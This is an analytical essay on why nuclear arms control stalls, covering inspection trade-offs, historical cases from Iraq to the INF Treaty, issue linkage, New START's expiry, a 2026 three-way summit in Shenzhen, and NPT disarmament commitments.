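The right side is Sudmark's temptation to cheat. Sudmark has a one in ten chance of getting the weapon, which would improve its position by 12, and the work subtracts 0.5. With the gain discounted by a factor of 0.95, the temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × 12 − 0.5 = 0.64.

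The left side is what Sudmark risks by cheating. S is the largest reward Norland could offer for compliance. Sudmark loses that reward if the weapon works, since everyone then knows about the weapon, or if the work fails and Norland detects the attempt. With a detection chance of 0.1, the left side is 0.95 × 0.19 × 3, or 0.54. That is less than 0.64, so Sudmark would cheat and the deal fails. With a detection chance of 0.5, the left side is 1.57 and the condition holds.

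The break-even point in this example is a detection chance of only about 14 percent, so Norland's intelligence can be far from perfect. Norland would need to watch more closely if Sudmark could build the weapon faster or if the weapon mattered more. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is therefore easier to monitor than a limit of zero. One hidden bomb matters much less when a rival already has a hundred than when it is supposed to have none.

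### How inspectors can destroy the deal

Now suppose Norland's satellites give it a 0.1 chance of detecting cheating, and inspectors would raise this to 0.5. If the inspectors learned only whether Sudmark was cheating, the deal would work. In Coe and Vaynman's model, some level of inspection would then always be enough, however tempting the weapon was.

But if the inspectors learn other secrets, Norland would do better in a conflict than before, and it may prefer to start one while it has the advantage. Sudmark can protect itself by throwing the inspectors out and starting work on the weapon. A deal has to give each side at least as much as it could get by breaking it in these ways, which requires that

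1 + δWₒ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here Wₒ is what Norland could expect from a conflict while Sudmark is open to inspection, and V, Sudmark's value without a deal, is still 5. The right side is the value of the whole dispute over time, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The detection test also changes, because Norland could now punish cheating by attacking Sudmark with knowledge of its secrets.

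| What inspectors learn | Conflict value to Norland | Conflict value to Sudmark | Detection test | Total needed, out of 20 | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether Sudmark is arming | 12 | 5 | 1.57 against 0.64 | 17.8 | Yes |
| A few other secrets | 14 | 4 | 1.05 against 0.74 | 19.7 | Yes |
| Many other secrets | 15 | 3 | 1.05 against 0.83 | 20.6 | No |

In the last row, the inspectors are good enough at catching cheats, but the two governments need a total of 20.6 and have only 20 to divide. The deal becomes impossible once Norland's conflict value passes about 14.3. Norland cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors have seen, so Sudmark keeps them out, and Norland then has no good way to tell whether Sudmark is arming. Both governments may sincerely want the limit, but in the terms of Post and colleagues' definition, they lack a workable solution.

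### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three very different rivalries. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, which Saddam Hussein planned to restart once sanctions ended, but he still obstructed the inspectors. A 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz found no evidence for the common explanation, that he wanted Iran to think he was still armed, and a good deal for another motive.

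The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. The Iraqi agency that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam himself, so inspectors could hardly investigate it without learning how to reach him. Inspecting his palaces carried the same risk. He and his officials discuss this danger in captured recordings. Nearly all of Iraq's obstruction happened at sites like these, and senior American officials took this obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

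Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. The recordings support the claim about inspection more strongly than the claim about war. A government that was already backing coups might not have been satisfied by any inspection report.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. They could do this without inspectors because battleships took years to build, usually in open yards. They never agreed on similar limits for armies and air forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because some of its military stocks had fallen "to a dangerously low level". Inspections would have revealed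 this weakness to other countries, including France, which might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

Even warships were harder to monitor than the British Admiralty believed. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a sceptical history, recounts that Germany announced the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when it displaced 41,700, or 19 percent more. The Admiralty was right that nobody could hide a whole battleship, but it rejected higher estimates of the ship's tonnage from its own intelligence service and began to accept the truth only after the ship had sunk.

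Coe and Vaynman found officials discussing the trade-off throughout the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things but also give away more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers, with inspectors in both countries. The Soviets refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors in their own plants. By the SALT I agreements of 1972, satellites could count missile silos, so the two countries limited silos and submarines, and the Americans dropped their demand for inspections. The balance of weapons had also changed since 1964, when the Soviet Union had fewer and a freeze would have kept it behind.

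The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is better evidence. It eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which were small and mobile enough to escape detection by satellite. The United States at first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". It backed away from that demand when officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories, and the CIA recommended having no inspections.

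One of the hardest problems was a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers developed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could tell which missile was leaving without anyone opening its container. The sensor let the Americans check for SS-20s while learning very little about the SS-25.

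Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, General Sergei Akhromeev objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions there were. The politicians outvoted him. They had come to think that inspections would embarrass the generals more than endanger the country. Coe and Vaynman reasonably count this as a new assessment of the trade-off, but the episode also suggests that it can seem less severe to leaders who want a deal.

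A government that doesn't want an agreement can use a dispute over inspections as an excuse, which makes inspections look like a bigger obstacle than they are. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviets to refuse and look unreasonable.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but that figure doesn't measure how often the trade-off prevents agreement. Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in all three settings they chose, and nobody has counted how many other failures to agree it caused.

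They also think it explains much of the domestic opposition to treaties. If inspections were harmless, both governments could accept as many as the most suspicious senators demanded. This explanation fits the 1999 American debate over the test ban, when opponents doubted that anyone could detect small explosions. It fits the bargaining over SALT II and New START less well, since Sam Nunn and Jon Kyl asked mainly for more military spending.

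### Weapons that look like civilian equipment

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 weapons technologies, all with some civilian use, and argue that two features matter. One is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how much inspection a treaty needs. The other is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might learn.

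| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Modest prospects: warships, combat aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Modest prospects: nuclear and chemical technology | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970 |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. Satellite images can reveal the plant but not show what it is producing, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are few and usually stand apart from other military sites, so the inspectors learn little about the country's other forces. When West German officials considered joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, they worried that inspectors working for the Soviets would steal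 industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

Anti-satellite weapons have both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but had trouble proving it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems. Two further attempts, in the early and late 1980s, also failed. Verification was a real difficulty, but the administration also favoured advanced missile defences and may not have wanted a broad ban anyway.

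Vaynman and Volpe call the worst group the "dead zone" and expect artificial intelligence to fall into it. They suggest that governments might do better to agree on how they use such technologies than on who may possess them. Other states can often see what a weapon does even when they can't inspect it, but by then the damage may already be done.

Vaynman and Volpe's classification requires a lot of judgement. Biotechnology since the 1950s is in the dead zone, yet most countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention. They count this as support for their theory because the convention has serious verification problems. That is reasonable, but a theory is hard to disprove if both a missing treaty and a weak one count as support for it. They also explain the missile limits of the 1970s differently from Coe and Vaynman, arguing that better satellites mattered less because Soviet military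 missiles had moved into silos and no longer looked like civilian space rockets. The move to silos and the improvement in satellites happened over the same few years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### The case against arms control

Some American critics think better inspections would solve the wrong problem. The strategist Colin Gray concluded in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". In his view, states need limits most when they are hostile, but a hostile state wants its weapons for a purpose and will not give up the useful ones. Once the hostility fades, both sides cut their forces, and a treaty only records what they would have done without it. The burst of agreements at the end of the Cold War fits this pattern well.

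Dodge adds that democracies find it harder than dictatorships to break treaties in secret. An American president faces scrutiny from courts, legislatures and newspapers, but nobody in Moscow or Pyongyang can hold the government to account in the same way. She also argues that democratic leaders are slow to expose cheating because voters would learn that a treaty their leaders had praised had left them less safe. Meanwhile, she argues, the treaty weakens support for the weapons that might counter the threat.

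| Agreement | What the other side did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Versailles Treaty, 1919 | Germany rearmed despite inspectors with access to almost the whole country | Britain and France largely stopped enforcing the limits after 1925 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk | The United States found it in 1983 and declared it a violation in 1985; Moscow admitted this in 1989 |
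| INF Treaty, 1987 | Russia violated the treaty's missile limits | The United States made the charge public in 2014 and withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Russia refused inspections, then suspended its participation in 2023 | American officials protested but did not respond by adding warheads |

The German case is a serious problem for anyone who relies on inspection alone. Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, wrote in the early 1960s that "detecting violations is not enough". Inspection deters cheating only if the violator expects to be punished when caught. In Coe and Vaynman's model, Norland always responds when it catches Sudmark. Suppose instead that Norland detects half of Sudmark's attempts but acts on only a quarter of those it detects. The chance that an attempt brings a penalty is then 12.5 percent, which is below the break-even point, so Sudmark cheats.

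Susan Koch, who worked on arms control at the White House, gave a similar account in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), the record of a symposium. She had studied non-compliance by Germany, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea, and judged that only the Soviet case ended well. She said only war had resolved the German and Iraqi violations. Iraq is a doubtful example, because it had given up its banned weapons before the 2003 invasion, though whether anyone could be sure of that remained unresolved.

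These critics make a strong case that governments should decide how to respond to violations before they sign a treaty. Dodge proposes that Congress require an administration to list the likely violations and how it would respond to each. But Koch's study covered only violations, so it cannot show how often states break treaties. It also does not show that the other side would have built fewer weapons without a treaty. Dodge also overstates some of the disadvantages of treaties. She writes that the ABM Treaty prohibited American research on missile defence, but it restricted testing and deployment and allowed research that stopped short of testing.

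Gray's claim has a different weakness. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals when they signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 and the INF Treaty, which eliminated an entire class of missiles, in 1987. Gray's defenders can answer that relations were already improving by 1987, or that the 1972 limits were unimportant. The first answer has some force. But if we call any treaty unimportant because hostile states were willing to sign it, no evidence could count against Gray's claim. Blaming every failure on a lack of political will has the same problem.

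### Seeking an advantage

Dodge and her colleagues complain that America's rivals use arms control to gain an advantage. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) agrees that states do this but points out that the United States does too. He says people pursue arms control for one of three purposes: disarmament, stability (limiting weapons that reward whoever strikes first), or keeping their own side ahead.

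Two rivals can both seek an advantage and still agree if they want different things. The Washington treaty allowed the United States five tons of battleships for every three allowed to Japan. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan stronger close to home. Rivals can also sign a treaty because they disagree about what it will do over time.

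Several of these motives shaped American policy on the ABM Treaty. Richard Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, thought that American electronics would eventually produce much better missile defences than the Soviets could build. They wanted twelve defensive sites. In August 1969, however, the Senate split 50–50 on the first stage, and the vice-president had to break the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system soon, so they supported a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low level.

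Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency, supported low limits for the opposite reason. He thought missile defences were dangerous whichever country had them, because a country that could block retaliation might be more willing to attack. In 1971 the Defense Department tried to get four American sites for every Soviet one, but the Soviets insisted on equality. The final treaty allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one. It gave Smith the strict, immediate limits he wanted, while Laird and Packard got permission to keep testing some equipment, freedom to do research and a clause that let either country leave. The United States used that clause to withdraw in 2002.

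The search for advantage therefore doesn't rule out an agreement, but it can prevent one in a way that Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out. They assume both sides know how an arms race would turn out. Suppose instead that Norland expects to get 12 from a race and Sudmark, which is overconfident, expects 9. Together they want 21, but there is only 20 to divide, so no treaty can satisfy both. The treaty fails even though the race would waste 3, and problems with inspection don't cause the failure.

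### When adversaries negotiate

Rival governments both have to want a deal before they can work out how to inspect each other's weapons. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thought that American, Russian and Chinese leaders did not yet want one. He argues that leaders weigh the downsides of having no agreement against the hope of getting better terms. The Cuban Missile Crisis made those downsides obvious to an earlier generation, and nothing comparable has happened since.

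Leaders also have a reason to hide their interest in arms control. A government that seems eager for it invites its rival to ask for something in return, possibly on an unrelated dispute. A Russian official who wants to restore nuclear limits may have to persuade colleagues who would rather keep the limits as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine. American officials worry that Russia will ask for concessions on Ukraine in exchange for those limits.

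At the National Institute's symposium, Robert Joseph, a former American official who negotiated the end of Libya's nuclear programme, made a related complaint about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. He thought the Americans had wanted a deal too much and conceded almost every point. Coe and Vaynman see at least one of those concessions differently. The agreement let inspectors monitor Iran's civilian nuclear plants extensively but did not give them easy access to its military bases, where they might have gathered information for an American attack. If the United States had demanded full access, it might have got no agreement.

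Another nuclear crisis might not make leaders more willing to negotiate. Weisiger notes that a crisis over Ukraine might frighten everyone, but it might also persuade Russia that nuclear threats work and that uncertainty about its arsenal is useful. In 1983, a Western military exercise may have looked to Moscow like preparation for an attack, but he sees little sign that the scare made governments much more open to arms control. He has somewhat more hope for pressure from other states and international organisations, though he expects its effect to be limited. If they call for talks, neither rival has to look as if it needs them.

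## How do other priorities displace arms control?

American, Russian and Chinese leaders all say they want to avoid a nuclear war, but in recent years each has put off talks about limits to pursue other priorities. Sometimes a leader has no time for arms control, and sometimes a government refuses to discuss it until it gets its way in another dispute, a tactic political scientists call issue linkage. Both happened during the last five years of New START.

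### A leader's attention

Governments deal with thousands of issues at once by giving each one to a department. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner explain in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that a department can carry on with existing policy, but a large change usually needs a decision from the top, where leaders take up big questions more or less one at a time. Most policies therefore stay much the same for years and then change suddenly. They found this pattern in decades of American federal budgets. Most programmes' budgets barely changed in a given year, a few changed enormously, and moderate changes were rarer than a bell curve would predict.

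Nuclear arms control looks similar, since governments made most of their cuts in a single decade. But this only weakly supports the theory, because the end of the Cold War would explain the burst of agreements even if leaders had unlimited time.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes how an issue gets onto a government's agenda, based on about 250 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. In his account, a big change becomes possible when officials see a problem, specialists have a solution ready and the political mood is favourable at the same time. These moments, which he called policy windows, usually close quickly, so specialists who start drafting a solution only when one opens are often too late.

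A treaty needs several governments to be receptive to arms control at the same time. If each government were receptive one year in four and their timing were unrelated, two governments would both be receptive one year in 16, and three would be one year in 64. The real odds are probably better, because a frightening crisis can get every government's attention at once. Even so, adding a third country to a negotiation could delay it a great deal.

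### Tying arms control to another quarrel

Suppose two rival countries, Norland and Sudmark, would each gain 3 units of benefit from a treaty limiting missiles. Norland is also shipping arms to a small country on Sudmark's border, and Sudmark would gain 4 units if the shipments stopped. Sudmark announces that it will sign the treaty only if Norland stops them.

| Cost to Norland of stopping the shipments | Value of the package to Norland | Value of the package to Sudmark | Result |
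|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Both sign |
| 5 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Norland refuses, and both get 0 |

Without the demand, both would have signed and gained 3. Sudmark doesn't know which cost is the true one. If it puts the chance of the lower cost at *p*, the demand brings it 7*p* on average, which is more than 3 when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Sudmark will accept a lower chance if it can drop the demand later. Waiting does it little harm when the danger of war in any one year seems small, so a low yearly risk can encourage linkage as well as neglect.

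Linkage can also make an agreement possible. Suppose the missile limit is worth 5 to Norland but −1 to Sudmark, so Sudmark won't agree to the limit on its own. If Norland adds a concession worth −2 to itself and 3 to Sudmark, Norland still gains 3 and Sudmark gains 2. Linkage prevents a deal when one side demands a concession that would hurt the other side more than the treaty would benefit it. Demands about Ukraine and Taiwan probably fall into this category for most American governments.

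### From extension to suspension

New START took effect in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. Donald Trump's first administration held out for a broader deal that would cover all Russian warheads and eventually include China, and it left office 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, agreed with Vladimir Putin within a week to extend the treaty for the full five years, and completed the extension on 3 February without needing a vote in the US Senate. This was a policy window of the kind Kingdon described, with a deadline close, a solution already in the treaty, and a new president who wanted it.

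A replacement treaty would have taken far more work. That summer Biden and Putin set up a dialogue on strategic stability, a balance in which neither side has a reason to strike first. Officials met three times. The United States broke off the dialogue after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

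The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. When Washington wanted to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. In November, Russia called off a meeting about inspections, and Russian officials cited the situation around Ukraine as one reason.

Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty on 21 February 2023. He said the United States was seeking Russia's strategic defeat while asking to inspect its nuclear sites. He also accused Western governments of helping Ukraine attack bases for Russia's long-range bombers. Russia stopped sharing data but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

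His complaint involved both linkage and the transparency–security trade-off. Refusing inspections was a way to punish the United States for supporting Ukraine, but Russia also had a military reason to keep foreigners away from bases that Ukrainian drones had hit. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason mattered.

In June 2023 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered to discuss nuclear limits with Russia without waiting for the two countries to settle their other differences. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly rejected the offer the following January, citing American support for Ukraine. The Russian position changed little after Trump returned to office. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Ryabkov* (2026), Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said in June 2026 that productive talks would first require noticeable shifts in American policy towards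 Russia, and that there had been none. He also wanted Britain and France to take part in any future discussion.

Chinese and American officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China chose not to continue the talks, citing American decisions to send arms to Taiwan. Taiwan may well explain why those two-way talks stopped, but not why China refuses to negotiate limits with both the United States and Russia. That refusal dates back to 2019, when Trump first proposed such talks.

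### An offer without a proper answer

Trump and Putin met in Alaska in August 2025, with less than six months of the treaty left. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) that arms control was on the schedule, but the meeting ended before they reached it. The war in Ukraine dominated the day. This is the best example from these years of one subject displacing another, although it relies on Kimball's brief account. It explains only why they didn't discuss arms control that day, since either president could have told his officials to take up the subject the following week.

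In September, Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's main limits for another year after it expired, to allow time for talks. His offer did not include inspections. Trump told reporters in October that it sounded like a good idea, but his government sent no formal reply. Kimball wrote in October 2026 that Trump had failed to respond to the offer, and two months later that Trump had turned it down. Either way, the treaty expired in February 2026, and American officials called for risk-reduction talks that would include China.

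*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, names two main obstacles to keeping the treaty's limits: the war in Ukraine and American concern that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small. The second was a considered argument for letting the treaty end, because its negotiators had set the American ceiling with only Russia in mind. A force large enough to deter Russia might be too small to deter Russia and China together, especially if one of them could take advantage of an American war with the other.

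American officials also objected that Russia refused inspections and that the treaty did not cover Russian short-range weapons. These are good reasons to want a different treaty, but weaker reasons to refuse a one-year pause. China's arsenal is so much smaller that it could not have caught up in a year, and Washington could have ended the arrangement if it had caught Russia adding warheads. Letting the treaty expire did not bring the inspectors back, and it removed Russia's legal duty to admit them.

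However, the offer may have suited Russia better than the United States. Many American missiles carry fewer warheads than they can hold, so the United States could probably have expanded its deployed force faster than Russia once the limits ended. An official who saw this advantage as useful pressure on Moscow and Beijing had little reason to give it up for a promise that inspectors could not check.

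### China's case against three-way talks

China argues that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts before it joins, because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. A three-way treaty would be difficult to design even if China dropped this demand. An equal ceiling at New START's level would leave China free to keep building for years. A freeze at present levels would make China permanently inferior. Anything in between requires a ratio, like the one the naval powers accepted for battleships in 1922, and China would have to accept a smaller number than its rivals.

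On the morning of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese say they will stop building if the United States gives up 2,000 weapons. That would be more than half of the roughly 3,700 warheads in the American military stockpile. This is Trump's account of the Chinese position and may not reflect a real offer.

Inspection is also a problem, because a country with few weapons depends more on hiding them. An enemy that learned where they all were might hope to destroy them in one attack. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore probably worse for China than for the United States and Russia.

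China proposes instead that the nuclear-armed states promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. The promise would apply equally to large and small arsenals, and if everyone kept it, no nuclear war could begin deliberately. But nobody can inspect a leader's intentions, and a government could break the promise in minutes. China has said it follows this policy since 1964, so it would concede little. The United States would give up a threat that it uses to protect allies against conventional attack. As in 1946, each side prefers a plan that requires more of the other.

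Trump raised three-way talks again when he met China's president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September 2026. The White House said he had "advocated for trilateral arms control negotiations", but Kimball noted that the Chinese summary of the meeting did not mention them.

| Government | What it wants first |
|---|---|
| United States | China's participation |
| China | Deep American and Russian cuts |
| Russia | A change in American policy towards Russia, and a place for Britain and France in the talks |

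China, the United States and Russia are each waiting for another government to move first. China will not join talks until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, the United States wants China included in any new limits, and Russia will not discuss limits until American policy changes. One of them would have to drop a condition, at least for a while, for talks to start.

### What the three presidents agreed in Shenzhen

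Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The meeting, the first of its kind, lasted 80 minutes, and nuclear weapons were on the agenda apparently because Trump insisted, Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

The presidents also talked about Ukraine, the Middle East, the Korean peninsula, shipping, the law of the sea, fuel supplies, the United Nations and the International Criminal Court. If they had divided the time equally among these eight subjects and nuclear weapons, each would have had about nine minutes, including any time for interpreters. They presumably didn't, but the other subjects still left too little time for any leader to negotiate a limit on warheads.

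They issued a short declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. It has four numbered points:

1. The three countries commit to reforming the United Nations.
2. They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
3. They say that international courts must respect the immunity of state officials and must not abuse their jurisdiction.
4. They reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

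The nuclear point is two sentences long. It sets no date for the dialogue, names nobody to run it, and does not mention limits or negotiations.

Putin acknowledged at a press conference that the summit declaration set no ambitious goals and said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He was more positive about the talks themselves, saying in Ivanov's transcript for the newspaper *Zavtra* that the leaders had reached mutual understanding, if not agreement, on several key subjects and that a free discussion had followed the prepared speeches. Kazakov's (2026) summary of the press conference for the Russian state broadcaster's website covered the summit, Ukraine, the damaged Crimean bridge and relations with Europe, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

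Kimball called the nuclear pledges "useful but woefully insufficient". He pointed out that the three countries had endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war in 2022, together with Britain and France, and had said more about disarmament then. The declaration's text supports his complaint that it contains no practical steps, though one would expect him to want more because he leads an organisation that campaigns for arms control.

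The day before the summit, Isabelle Williams had proposed an easier test of its success in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026). She thought a commitment by the leaders, with clear instructions to start expert talks, would be a significant result. She suggested, among other things, that the United States and China begin negotiating an agreement to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles. The leaders made a general commitment in Shenzhen but announced no such instructions.

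Xi may have left a little room for arms control talks. In a statement before the meeting, he repeated that the world should eventually destroy all its nuclear weapons, but he left out China's demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China takes part in arms control. The omission may reflect a change of policy, or he may just have been polite as the host.

The Russian government soon lowered expectations. According to RIA Novosti's *Ryabkov Assesses the Possibility of Resuming Dialogue on Nuclear Arms* (2026), Ryabkov said on 20 November that the summit might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds for expecting formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries. Kommersant's *Ryabkov* (2026) adds that he thought it rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapon were appearing. Five days later, Putin's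 foreign policy aide, Yuri Ushakov, said that the foreign ministries would continue their work but had no three-way consultations planned. According to Life.ru's *Ushakov* (2026), he added that the ministries could arrange further contacts themselves. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also promised coordination among officials. Kimball wrote in the December issue of his association's magazine that the United States still had no negotiations under way with either country.

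### Does "competing priorities" name a cause?

The claim that other priorities displaced arms control is useful only if it could turn out to be wrong. If it means only that a government did something other than limit its weapons, it is as circular as blaming a lack of political will. Two testable versions are that leaders wanted limits but were too busy, and that they had time to consider limits but decided something else was worth more. Evidence about time, staff and concessions can help distinguish between them.

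| Evidence | If leaders were too busy | If they valued something else more |
|---|---|---|
| Time | They act when a decision is quick and easy | They leave even quick decisions unmade |
| Staff | Officials have proposals ready and are waiting for approval | Officials have no instructions to prepare proposals |
| Concessions | They make offers once they get to the subject | They get to the subject and offer nothing |

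The evidence suggests that American leaders had time to accept Putin's offer but gave limits on nuclear weapons a low priority. Accepting would have required a decision and a public statement, with no new inspections to design. Biden had completed the 2021 extension in two weeks, whereas Trump's government had more than four months to answer Putin. It also had time for other nuclear matters. In January 2025 Trump announced a large expansion of missile defences, which Perry World House gives as an example of nuclear-armed states relying on deterrence rather than cooperation.

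There is less public evidence about staff. American officials say they have held quiet, mid-level talks with China about its nuclear forces and testing, so at least some staff are working on the subject. There seems to have been less contact with Russia. RIA Novosti's *Russia and the US Have No Dialogue on Arms Control, Ryabkov Says* (2026) reports that Ryabkov said in October 2026 that the two countries had no arms control dialogue apart from occasional meetings on the margins of other events. It would be more informative to know how many officials each government has assigned to draft a new treaty, and whether they have authority to propose numerical limits.

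Linkage has to be tested differently, by checking whether governments stick to their own conditions. Russia offered to keep New START's limits despite the war in Ukraine and its complaints about American policy. Chinese officials met Americans in 2026 to discuss accusations of secret nuclear testing, despite the unsettled dispute over Taiwan. Both governments could evidently separate the issues when they wanted to. But these were easy steps. Russia has not let American inspectors back in, and China has not discussed a ceiling on its warheads. The disputes over Ukraine and Taiwan may be a real obstacle to these harder steps, even if governments use them only as an excuse to avoid easy ones.

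Arms control can fail because leaders value something else more, and that choice is sometimes defensible. Many Americans would consider it a bad bargain to abandon Ukraine in return for inspections of Russian missile bases. Saying that the United States lacked political will would hide its choice to put Ukraine ahead of inspections.

The concessions offered in Shenzhen are the hardest evidence to explain by a lack of time. Trump had put nuclear weapons on the agenda, and the other two presidents were in the room. In public he said that giving up nuclear weapons was not easy, and he offered no cut. He could have asked Xi whether the figure of 2,000 was a genuine condition, or proposed a smaller reduction to see what China would do in return. If he did either in private, the three presidents left it out of their declaration.

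## Why do international promises and talks on disarmament stall?

Xi, Putin and Trump's promise in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks is too recent to judge. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a better test of whether governments keep their promises, because it is legally binding and took effect in 1970.

The NPT has 191 members, five of which have nuclear weapons and are known as the P5. The others promised never to acquire them. In return, under Article VI, every member "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament. The members also promised to negotiate a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would cover other weapons too. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

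### A duty to negotiate, or to finish?

The International Court of Justice found in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) that Article VI requires governments to do more than take part in talks. All fourteen judges agreed that states must "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament, which the court called "an obligation to achieve a precise result". They agreed on this even though they split 7–7 on whether using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, a question decided by the president's casting vote.

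The opinion was advisory, so it was not binding, and it set no deadline. Even a government that keeps a promise to negotiate honestly cannot guarantee that its rivals will agree.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states to enforce the duty, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed those three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the promise, because it found that the parties had had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands sued. In the British case the judges split 8–8, and the president again cast the deciding vote.

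### Thirteen steps and 64 actions

The NPT originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely and agreed on a short programme of disarmament measures at the same conference. In *Grading Progress on 13 Steps Toward Disarmament*, Squassoni (2009) doubts that the nuclear-armed members could have got the indefinite extension without committing to such measures.

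In 2000 the members agreed on a longer list, the thirteen practical steps. These included bringing the test ban into force, negotiating an end to the production of bomb material, and preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Two years later the United States withdrew from that treaty. The Bush administration and France both rejected the thirteen steps as a package.

Squassoni graded each of the P5 on its progress from 2000 to 2008. All five earned full marks on only two steps: halting nuclear testing and reaffirming that their ultimate objective was general and complete disarmament, which required only a statement. Some also did well on other steps. For example, Britain, France and Russia had ratified the test ban, and the United States, Britain and France had reduced their forces without waiting for a treaty.

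The 2010 review conference adopted a plan with 64 actions. *The NPT Action Plan* (Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson, 2015) checks what governments had done about each one by February 2015.

| Part of the 2010 plan | Actions | No progress | Limited progress | Moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | 22 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons | 24 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | 18 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

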